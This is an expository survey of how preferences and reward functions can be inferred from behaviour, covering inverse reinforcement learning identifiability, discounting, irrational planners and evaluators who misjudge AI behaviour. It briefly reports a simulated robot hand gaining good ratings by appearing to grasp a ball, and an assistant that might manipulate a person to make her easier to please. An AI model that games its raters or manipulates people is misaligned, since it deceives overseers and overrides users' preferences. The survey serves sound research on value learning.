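The method has two stages. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by pairing up the states and letting the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and similar rounds find the worst. She then places the agent in each remaining state and lets it either stay or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. By adjusting the odds, she finds those at which the agent would be indifferent, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's method does for a pear, and she can test all the states in the same experiment. With 100 states, seven rounds find the best state and seven find the worst. Ten more determine every other state's reward to within a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst states' rewards.

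Few experimenters have so much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x may care only about x, or may also get a smaller reward from square y whenever it passes through. If a new wall makes x much harder to reach and the agent settles at y instead, y must be rewarding. The experimenter can then estimate the reward at y from the distances. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.8 and y is four steps away in the opposite direction from x. If the agent prefers x when x is ten steps away but y when x is eleven steps away, the reward at y is between 0.8⁷ and 0.8⁶ (21 to 26 per cent) of the reward at x.

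They tested this approach on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They found that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible was effective.

Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough if the agent's choices are noisy, because the rate of each choice gives the size of the difference in value between the options. Let y be the reward of the course and z the reward of the job. Suppose the student enrols 73 per cent of the time when every graduate gets the job. Her log odds are then 1, so y + 0.9z = 1. After a recession only five graduates in nine get the job, and she enrols 5 per cent of the time. Her log odds are about −3, so y + 0.5z = −3. Subtracting gives 0.4z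 = 4, so the job has a reward of 10 and the course a reward of −8. If she had still enrolled 73 per cent of the time, z would have been 0.

The same calculation would work with two students who had the same rewards but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove that two different discount factors or two different sets of dynamics determine the reward function up to a constant, provided the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. The two environments cannot identify the reward function if a non-constant potential in the first would change it in the same way as a non-constant potential in the second. For example, a second environment that changed only the student's journey to the course would not show how much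 she wanted the job.

When the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the log odds cause large errors in the estimated reward. If the discount factors were 0.90 and 0.89, the observer would find z by dividing the difference in log odds by 0.01. An error of 0.05 in that difference would change the estimated reward of the job by 5.

Complete identification may also be unnecessary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof from 2022 that learned rewards transfer to other environments if the transition tables of the observed environments are linearly independent, even when the reward function is not fully identified. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) sets a similar goal for games, where one player's behaviour is part of the other's environment. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies can recover the rewards exactly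 only if a certain system of linear equations has a unique solution. The paper therefore looks for rewards that preserve, at least approximately, how one player responds to the other.

### Deadlines

A single environment can provide the variation if the agent has a deadline. Someone who enrols on an accounting course a month before retiring has no time to benefit from an accounting job, so she probably likes accounting. Cao and colleagues, extending 2021 work by Kim and others, consider an agent with a fixed number of steps left whose rewards for each action stay the same over time. As the deadline approaches, the future matters less, and the change in the agent's behaviour helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones.

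This identifies the reward function up to a constant if the observer knows the reward at the deadline and two conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and her possible sequences of actions must divide her time between the states in sufficiently varied ways. The first condition fails, for example, if her states alternate between day and night whatever she does. With γ = 0.9, we can add 9 to every daytime reward and subtract 10 from every night-time reward. The changes to each day and the night after it then cancel after discounting. For any deadline, the values of all her options change by the same amount, so her behaviour would never show whether she prefers days to nights.

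### Unknown patience

All these calculations assume that the observer knows how the agent discounts the future. If she doesn't, she cannot infer it from one policy. For each discount factor from 0 up to, but not including, 1, the formula from Cao and colleagues gives a reward function that fits the policy. A student who enrols 73 per cent of the time may be patient and want the job, or may care only about the present and enjoy the course.

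Changing the dynamics is not always enough to identify the reward function. The student's response to the recession shows that the course has a reward of −8 and that the job is worth 9 to her when she enrols. But the job's reward could be 10 if her discount factor is 0.9, or 18 if it is 0.5.

To distinguish these, the observer could change the delay. Suppose the job starts one step later and the wait has no reward. If γ is 0.9, the prospect of the job is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the log odds of enrolling are 0.1. If γ is 0.5, it is worth 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 and the log odds are −3.5. She would enrol about half the time in the first case and about 3 per cent of the time in the second. The observer must assume that the delay affects nothing else she cares about, much as Koopmans assumed that rain does not affect demand.

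### Discounting that is not exponential

The model so far uses exponential discounting, in which each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive number k, so the first step of delay reduces the weight by a larger proportion than later steps do.

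An observer who assumes the wrong form of discounting can fit the data perfectly and still infer the wrong rewards. Suppose the student discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and her rewards are −8 for the course and 18 for the job. The prospect of the job is worth 9 to her normally and 6 if the job starts one step later. An observer who assumes exponential discounting divides 6 by 9, concludes that γ is 2/3, and infers a reward of 13.5 for the job. A delay of two steps would expose the mistake, because the prospect would be worth 4.5 rather than the 4 that exponential discounting predicts.

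Hyperbolic discounting also makes preferences change over time. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership and then either exercise or go home. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth

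−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

before she buys, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

Her choice depends on how she deals with this conflict. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy it. Under exponential discounting, and no other form, such reversals never happen, so the three agents would behave alike.

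Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of all three agents in environments that must end within a fixed number of steps. For naïve and sophisticated agents, they prove that an observer who knows the discount function can recover the values of the actions in each state, up to one free number per state. This free number is the counterpart of potential shaping, but no simple formula gives the matching rewards, so the observer has to calculate them backwards from the final step. They leave open the exact result for resolute agents, because a resolute agent's choice in a state can depend on when she gets there.

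They also show that these rewards can be too ambiguous to predict what a person would do if she discounted differently. The hyperbolic student with rewards of (−8, 18) values enrolling at −8 + 18/2 = 1. A student with rewards of (6, −10), who likes the course and hates the job, also values it at 6 − 10/2 = 1. If they discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9, enrolling would be worth 8.2 to the first and −3 to the second. An adviser who regarded the student's impatience as a weakness, and wanted to recommend what she would choose without it, could not tell from her enrolment whether to recommend enrolling.

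Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in nearly all environments of this kind whenever the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. Besides hyperbolic discounting, the theorem covers two exponential discount factors, such as 0.9 and 0.5, because an observer who could predict behaviour under both would have the information that Cao and colleagues use to identify the rewards. The theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment, so observing behaviour in others may still resolve the ambiguity. For example, the recession would reduce the log odds of enrolling to −3 for the student who wants the job, but raise them to about 3.2 for the one who hates it.

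The observer must also know what kind of agent is making the choices. A customer who buys a gym membership and goes home may be naïve about her future choices, or she may discount exponentially and like owning a membership.

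## Choosers who make mistakes

A person's choices depend both on what she values and on how she turns those values into actions. An observer who watches her buy a gym membership and then go home instead of exercising sees neither. Most methods of inferring preferences assume that people always choose the best option, or that their errors are random. But people also make systematic errors, such as giving in to temptation or misjudging probabilities. An observer who allows for errors of any kind has to infer both a person's values and how she acts on them from a single record of her behaviour.

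### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the procedure that turns a person's reward function into a policy her planner. If R is the reward function and p is the planner, her policy is

π = p(R).

The planner may be perfectly rational, or it may include any mixture of biases, habits and false beliefs. The observer wants to find R, and Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that she knows the whole policy π, which covers what the person would do in every situation. She therefore could not learn more by changing the environment, as Amin and Singh's experimenter did.

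Even so, every reward function fits every policy. For any policy π and reward function R, the planner p that returns π for every reward function satisfies p(R) = π.

Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee on Monday and again on Tuesday, and picks tea both times. There are four possible policies for the two days. To keep the numbers small, suppose that planners respond only to whether tea is better than coffee, worse or equally good on each day, which gives nine kinds of reward function. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each kind, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 planners. For each kind of reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners assign the policy of choosing tea on both days. An observer who thinks that all planners are equally likely, whatever the person wants, therefore learns nothing about her rewards from her two choices of tea.

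Now suppose an assistant has to bring her a drink, and each drink has a reward between −1 and 1. If it always brings tea, she could lose as much as 2 per drink, since coffee may be worth 1 to her and tea −1. Tossing a coin reduces the largest possible expected loss to 1, and no other rule does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its expected loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

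### Explanations that always fit

Three explanations fit any policy at all. For the tea drinker, they are as follows:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower immediate reward |

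Armstrong and Mindermann call these explanations degenerate. Under the first, she has no preferences. Under the second, she never makes a mistake, because her reward function gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does. We could give a stone a utility function in the same way. Under the third, she always makes the worst choice.

They also show how to reverse any explanation. Let −p be the planner that changes the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

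−p(−R) = p(R),

because the two changes of sign cancel. Suppose the tea drinker really values coffee at 0.8 and tea at 0.5, but her planner adds 0.4 to whichever drink is nearer. Tea was nearer on both days, so she took it, by 0.9 to 0.8. The reversed explanation gives coffee a reward of −0.8 and tea −0.5, and its planner changes the signs back before doing the same sum. Both explanations predict that she will take whichever drink is nearer, but the first implies that an assistant should bring her coffee and the second that it should bring tea.

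*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, compares such explanations to a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Unlike the choice between that theory and general relativity, the choice between explanations of behaviour can have practical consequences. A commenter on the post imagines an AI system that infers that people don't really want coffee and drink it only because of some limitation or mistake. Another system that predicts behaviour equally well might infer that people want heroin, because they would seek it if they tried it, and that they are making a mistake by not trying it.

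The same ambiguity affects manipulation. A person's policy includes what she would do if an assistant had manipulated her. If the assistant talks her into ordering coffee, she may want coffee in those circumstances, or the assistant may have overridden her preference for tea. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an assistant unsure which explanation is right might manipulate her if that could make her much easier to please.

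### Whether simplicity can decide

Evidence never changes the odds between observationally equivalent explanations, so any reason to favour one has to come from the prior. Occam's razor, the principle that we should favour simpler hypotheses, gives us a reason to reject the angels. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether it could also pick out the right explanation of behaviour. They measure how complex an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(p, R), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

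K depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true explanation and every other explanation needs an enormous program. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions. Three of them turn an explanation into one of the degenerate explanations of the same policy, and the fourth reverses it. A language is c-reasonable if no conversion ever adds more than c bits to the shortest program:

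K(converted explanation) − K(p, R) ≤ c, for every p and R.

They rely on intuition for how small c should be, but the conversions are easy to write. For example, a program can produce the greedy explanation by applying p to R to get the policy, giving a reward of 1 to the actions in the policy and 0 to all others, and adding an instruction to take the action with the highest reward.

They prove two results for any c-reasonable language:

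- Each degenerate explanation is at most c bits more complex than the simplest explanation that fits the policy.
- An explanation and its reversal differ in complexity by at most c bits.

The first result follows from applying the conversions to the simplest explanation. The second holds because reversing an explanation twice restores the original, so neither version can be more than c bits longer than the other.

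A simplicity prior may still favour one explanation over its reversal. The usual prior gives each explanation a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so an explanation 10 bits shorter than its reversal gets 1,024 times the weight. But the theorem does not guarantee that the true explanation is the shorter one.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Penalising programs that take a long time to run would not exclude the indifferent explanation, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity would not exclude it either, because its rewards are all zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity would not exclude the other two explanations, because their planners are trivial. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but would still allow combinations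 of them, such as treating the tea drinker as indifferent on Monday and greedy on Tuesday.

### Whether acceptable explanations are more complex

The theorems do not establish how complex the explanation that people would accept is, so it might be as simple as the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex, in which case a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate explanations. They cannot prove the conjecture, because nobody has formally defined an acceptable explanation, but they offer three arguments for it.

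First, an acceptable explanation contains a lot of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who hear arguments about Allais's lotteries sometimes change their minds about which choices are rational. Third, philosophers and scientists have long looked for a simple way to separate people's goals from their errors and have not found one.

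The first argument is not enough by itself, because the policy already contains the size of each effect. An observer who knows the policy knows how much more people pay for chocolate after seeing a high number, and needs further information only to say which part of the payment is a mistake. The conjecture therefore depends mainly on the second argument, that a short program cannot derive such judgements from the policy.

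The conjecture is open to some doubt, because goals often make behaviour easier to describe. Suppose a woman drives to work, takes another road when the usual one is closed, and takes the train when it snows. "She wants to get to work" is shorter than a list of her journeys. If the shortest program for a person's policy already combines goals with a method of pursuing them, an observer might be able to turn it into an acceptable explanation by adding only a few bits. The conjecture would then be false, but the theorems would still hold, so the acceptable explanation would at best tie with the degenerate ones.

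### Evidence from inside the head

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows only the policy. Two people with the same policy might reach their decisions in different ways, and Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how they do so. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose.

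They describe two algorithms she might be using. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and has her call if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and has her call if it is below a half. Both lead her to call in this case. Anyone who could read the algorithm would know what she wanted if its variables meant what their names suggested, but the variables in a brain have no names.

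Armstrong later distinguished three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, we know its policy, which is what it does in every situation. With white-box access, we also know its algorithm, and with structured access, we also know which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences and so on. He thinks simplicity is a good guide to the algorithm behind a given policy but a poor guide to what the algorithm's parts mean, because the same algorithm can be labeled in many ways.

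Suppose a scan of a woman's brain finds the numbers 0.9 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, and she always takes the drink with the higher number. The numbers might measure how much she likes each drink or how likely she thinks it is to be hot. To decide between such interpretations, Armstrong proposes further assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If the number for tea falls as soon as she hears that the pot is cold, it probably does not measure only how much she likes tea.

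*Figuring out what Alice wants* describes the inference of preferences as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". We could soon find out what Alice wanted by watching her in other situations, such as after she glimpsed Bob's cards, because we assume that she is like other people. The theorem also allows an agent that wants love but acts in every situation like someone who wants money, though nobody would think it human. People largely agree about when someone is angry or too drunk to think clearly, so Armstrong proposes to find the assumptions they share and build them into the method of inference.

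A commenter objects that learning these assumptions is no easier than learning preferences, since the same theorem applies to both. Armstrong agrees that it is no easier, but thinks looking inside the brain could solve both problems. He would look for the mental models in which a person labels some outcomes as better than others. The commenter thinks this is promising but sees another problem. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, her brain contains a model of him that includes his preferences, and the observer needs some way to tell that those preferences are not hers.

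### What people say about their own errors

We could also ask people whether their choices were mistakes. In *When Choices are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) gave subjects an incentive to report which axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider when their choices conflicted with axioms they had endorsed. A majority wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to satisfy them. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes.

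This conclusion needs an assumption about the planner. What people say and how they revise their choices are also part of their policy, so the degenerate explanations fit them too. On the greedy explanation, for instance, a subject gets a reward for her first choice and another for changing it. To treat the revised choice as the one she really prefers, we have to assume that people judge their choices more accurately than they make them. But some subjects might revise a good choice to seem consistent.

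Commenters on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about inferring a utility function for an AI system to maximise, call an assumption about how people make mistakes a "mistake model". One discusses a model in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they say how they want their lives to go. He notes that this model could also be false. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they care about.

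### Learning the planner from known goals

If an observer knows what a person wants in one task, her behaviour in that task is evidence about her planner. Suppose someone claims that the tea drinker prefers coffee but always takes whatever is nearest. We could put $1 in a nearby envelope and $5 in one further away, tell her what they contain, and let her take one. If she takes the $5, she does not always take the nearest thing.

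In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this idea on simulated agents with various biases. They trained a model of the planner on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in other tasks. In another version, they had no known rewards and assumed that the planner was close to rational. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned planner only approximated exact planning, which reduced accuracy more than learning the bias improved it.

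For the first version to work, the person must use the same planner in both kinds of task. The theorem allows a planner that is careful with money and careless with drinks, and real people may be like this, since careful thinking takes effort. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, give a test for whether a pattern of apparent mistakes fits someone who gathers only as much information as is worth the effort. A customer who orders tea without reading the list of coffees may miss a coffee she would have preferred, but reading the list may not have been worth the trouble.

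### Bets that reveal mistakes

Economists face the same problem when they try to work out what makes people better off. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices alone could not show this even if people were perfectly rational and we had unlimited data. A person's well-being may depend on the options she has as well as on the one she takes. Someone who always shares when she can may enjoy sharing, or she may do it only to avoid guilt and would be happier without the option. Her choices from any given set of options are the same in both cases. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that every account of welfare needs some assumption that choices cannot test, so an assumption about mistakes is no worse in principle than the assumption that people make none.

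*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes a method for inferring the preferences of people who make mistakes. The observer first makes a minimal assumption about what a person wants, so that her bets reveal her beliefs. He then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, he looks for a general theory of her mistakes, which he can use to infer her preferences in other situations.

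In their main example, a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row. A bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45 if the next toss is tails, and a bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55 if it is heads. Let t be the probability that the person gives to tails. If she wants the best chance of winning the dollar and bets on tails, then

0.45t ≥ 0.55(1 − t), so t ≥ 0.55.

The true probability is 0.5, so she has made a mistake. If she also bets on heads after six tails, she seems to believe the gambler's fallacy that a side of the coin is "due" when it has not come up for a while.

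After another six heads, she chooses to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and strictly prefers this to the opposite arrangement. If b and h are her utilities for the two kinds of berry, then tb + (1 − t)h > th + (1 − t)b, or

(2t − 1)(b − h) > 0.

Changing the sign of both factors leaves her choice the same, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanations. She may think tails more likely and prefer blueberries, or think heads more likely and prefer huckleberries. Her bets for money show that she thinks tails more likely, so she must prefer blueberries. This inference assumes that she wants the dollar and that it is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that the second assumption fails for people who already have a stake in the event, such as Mr Smith.

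Bets can also show whether people mispredict their own behaviour. The customer who buys a gym membership could choose whether to receive a small payment for exercising or for going home. If she chooses exercising and then always goes home, she was wrong about what she would do. The payment must be too small to affect her decision, since otherwise she might choose to be paid for exercising as an incentive. If she sometimes exercises and sometimes goes home, even a small payment might act as an incentive, and Kőszegi and Rabin have found no way to recover her beliefs in that case.

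There is evidence that people mispredict their preferences even in familiar situations. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which experienced heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were currently deprived, although the future situation was the same for both.

Knowing that someone has made a mistake does not always tell us what she wants. A pregnant woman may prefer to give birth without anaesthetic and predict that she will, but ask for it during labour. If she underestimated the pain, her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. If she understood the pain but lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, her earlier choice is the better guide. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that would distinguish the two explanations.

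### Welfare from inconsistent choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to judge people's welfare without first deciding which choices are mistakes. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a customer orders whichever of tea and coffee the menu lists first, but never orders soup when either is available. By this rule, tea and coffee are both better for her than soup, but her choices do not settle which of the two is better.

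This relation has no cycles. If it had one, every option in the cycle would be worse than another option in it, so she could not choose anything from a menu of only those options. But it may leave many pairs of options unranked, and it treats a consistent mistake as a preference. If someone always takes tea because she falsely believes that coffee is bad for her heart, tea counts as better for her.

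Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. With fewer conflicting choices, the observer may be able to rank more pairs of options. But the evidence has to come from outside the choices, and deciding which choices to discard amounts to an assumption about the person's planner, the process that turns her preferences into choices.

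### Evaluators who misjudge what they rate

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems do, and people can be wrong about what they are rating. In a case from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it good ratings when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If we know that she thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from her good rating that she values grasping it.

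They assume that an evaluator cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each feature i a weight rᵢ. Let λᵢ(x) be how strongly behaviour x really has the feature, and εᵢ(x) how strongly she believes it does. Then

her rating of x = Σ εᵢ(x)rᵢ,
the true value of x to her = Σ λᵢ(x)rᵢ.

The observer knows the ratings, the true features of each behaviour and the features the rater believes each behaviour has, but not the weights she gives to the features. The remaining ambiguity is the set of changes to the weights that would leave every rating the same but change the true value of some behaviour. If the weights could be any numbers, there is no ambiguity exactly when the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features she believes are present in the behaviours she rates.

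Lang and Forré give the example of a child who rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 show that the weights are 2 for a non-linear plot and −1 for moral lessons. The other weights must then be −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness, so the observer can work out how much the child would like any other story. Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. If the observer knew that children's weights for scariness and moral lessons are always equal and opposite, story 3 would not be needed.

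The observer may still be able to find the weights when some of the evaluator's beliefs are wrong. In a simplified version of another of their examples, a programmer rates computer programs and cares only about whether they work and whether they have a security flaw. She gives a rating of 2 to a program that works and has no flaw, and the same rating to one that works but has a flaw she overlooks. An observer who assumed she had noticed the flaw would conclude that she didn't mind it. One who knew she had missed it would conclude only that working is worth 2, since her ratings would fit any weight for flaws, even a positive one.

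Suppose she then notices a flaw in a third program, which works, and rates it −3. A flaw must have a weight of −5, so the second program, which she rated 2, is really worth −3 to her too. Because the observer knows what she believed about each program, he can correct her rating of the second without telling her about its flaw.

This method assumes that the observer knows the evaluator's beliefs, which her ratings alone would not reveal. Lang and Forré relax this assumption. In their version, the observer can use any model of her that can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values possible under the correct model. Such a model may leave more ambiguity than the correct one, but if it leaves none, it gives the right values.

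Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large AI model, whose internal representations would supply the features. To estimate what the evaluator believes, developers could prompt the same AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they have not tested it. The approach also requires the evaluator to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. If she never recognised a security flaw, and the observer knew nothing else about her weights, he could not infer from her ratings how much she minded flaws, however accurately he modelled her beliefs.

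## What assumptions and experiments can add

Every method described so far relies on some assumption about the chooser that her choices often cannot confirm. An observer who wants a more precise answer can assume more about her or give her new choices to make. If he can do neither, he may have to act while several utility functions still fit her choices.

### The price of a precise answer

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) summarises empirical research as "assumptions + data → conclusions". With the same data, stronger assumptions lead to stronger but less credible conclusions, because each added assumption could be false. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He regards credibility as subjective, so the law does not determine how much an observer should assume.

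Suppose a person is indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. An observer assigns a utility of 0 to receiving nothing and 1 to receiving $100, and wants to know the utility of $50. The table adds assumptions one at a time.

| What the observer assumes | Utility of $50 |
|---|---|
| She prefers more money to less | Between 0 and 1 |
| She also maximises expected utility | Between 0.5 and 1 |
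| Each extra dollar also adds no more utility than the last | Between 0.67 and 1 |
| Her utility is also a power of the amount | 0.71 |

If she maximises expected utility, $25 has a utility of 0.5, so $50 must have more. If we also assume that extra dollars never become more valuable, $50 must have a utility of at least 0.67, because it is a third of the way from $25 to $100 and so must add at least a third of the remaining 0.5. If we assume instead that utility is a power of the fraction of $100 she receives, that power must be the square root, which gives $50 a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71.

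How much the observer needs to assume depends on what he wants to predict. Suppose she can choose between $50 and a 40 per cent chance of $100. Expected utility alone implies that she would take the $50. If the chance is 60 per cent, he also needs the third assumption to predict her choice. If it is 75 per cent, he can predict her choice only with the last assumption, which implies that she would gamble.

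That answer may be wrong. Perhaps she needs $50 for a train home, so its utility is 0.9. The first three assumptions still hold, but she would now take the $50. Repeating the original question would not reveal the mistake, because the square root fits her answer to it.

A second observer might instead assume that her willingness to take a given gamble does not depend on how much money she has. The same indifference then gives $50 a utility of 0.77, and he predicts that she will take the $50. Manski calls such exact but contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes". He thinks they are common because scientists and the public reward strong, simple findings.

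People often choose between such hypotheses by picking the simplest. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to do this, though he admitted that the choice would be somewhat arbitrary. Manski replies that Friedman never explained why scientists must choose one hypothesis when they could report what each one predicts. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a procedure much like the one in the table, starting with what the data alone imply and reporting how each assumption shrinks the set. An observer can also start from the bottom row and weaken his assumptions until he finds them acceptable, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

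A range can also be wrong. If the person's utility is proportional to money but she gives an even chance a weight of only 0.25, she will also be indifferent between $25 and the gamble. Her utility for $50 is then 0.5, which is outside the range in the third row.

### Which errors an observer can afford

A behavioural model used to infer a reward function from a policy will almost certainly be wrong in some way. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine how wrong the model can be before it leads to the wrong rewards.

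Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the true one. If the agent's reward function is R₂, the observer sees the policy g(R₂) and settles on some R₁ that would explain it under his own model. His model is robust to this error if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent

for his purposes. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can explain every policy g could produce, and that f would lead to an equivalent reward function if it were true. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The looser one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

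| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates, looser standard | Errors it tolerates, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | None | None |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise parameter |
| The agent maximises return plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

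If the noise parameter β is 0.5 and the observer assumes it is 1, he infers rewards half as large as the true ones, but they rank every policy in the same order. The looser standard allows much larger errors in the Boltzmann-rational model. The observer takes the most frequent action in each state to be the best one, and he is right even if his formula for the noise is wrong. But he will be wrong if a bias, such as taking whichever drink is nearest, makes the agent choose a worse action more often than the best one.

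Small errors about the discount factor can be much more serious. The student's true rewards are −8 for the accounting course and 10 for the job, so enrolling is worth 1 to her at her discount factor of 0.9. If the observer knew the discount factor, every reward function that fitted her behaviour would also make enrolling worth 1. But if he assumes 0.89, rewards of 179 for the course and −200 for the job fit, because 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1. Anyone who used these rewards with the correct discount factor would value enrolling at 179 − 0.9 × 200 = −1 and advise her to stay at home.

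Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the error is. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For all three models, any error in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the inferred rewards have almost nothing to do with the true ones. (The result for the discount factor excludes environments in which actions never affect what happens next.)

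These are worst cases. An observer who knows that all the student's rewards lie between -10 and 10 would misjudge the value of enrolling by at most 0.1, which could reverse his advice only if she was nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced them.

Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. If enrolling is worth 0.01 to one student and −0.01 to another, a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 implies that they enrol 50.25 and 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight mismeasurement would lead an observer to confuse these opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate show that every continuous behavioural model has this problem. They add that their proof concerns only agents who care very little about anything, and that an observer could reasonably exclude such agents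 from the start. Given their overall results, they recommend testing learned rewards carefully and suggest combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

### Choosing the next question

An observer who can offer new choices has to decide which ones, since experiments take time and money. In *Modeling the Modeler*, Payró and Piermont (2024) propose a theory of how to decide. They describe an experiment by its menu and by how much of the subject's choice the observer can see. An online platform, for example, might see which shop a customer visited but not what she bought there. Each possible observation identifies the set of utility functions that would have produced it.

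They argue that a rational ranking of experiments should follow three principles:

- Information Monotonicity: if one experiment always narrows the possibilities at least as far as another, it is at least as good.
- Structural Invariance: two experiments that could identify the same sets of utility functions are equally good.
- Identification Separability: the value of narrowing the possibilities to a certain set does not depend on what the observer would have learned if the subject had chosen differently.

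Suppose the observer may also pick an experiment at random, and ranks such lotteries over experiments by expected utility. Payró and Piermont prove that his ranking then follows the three principles if and only if he maximises Expected Identification Value,

Σ τ(W)μ(W),

where the sum covers every set W that the experiment could identify. Here μ(W) is the prior probability that the subject's utility function is in W, and τ(W) is how much it is worth to the observer to know that it is. He may value knowledge in any way he likes, provided that more of it never makes him worse off on average.

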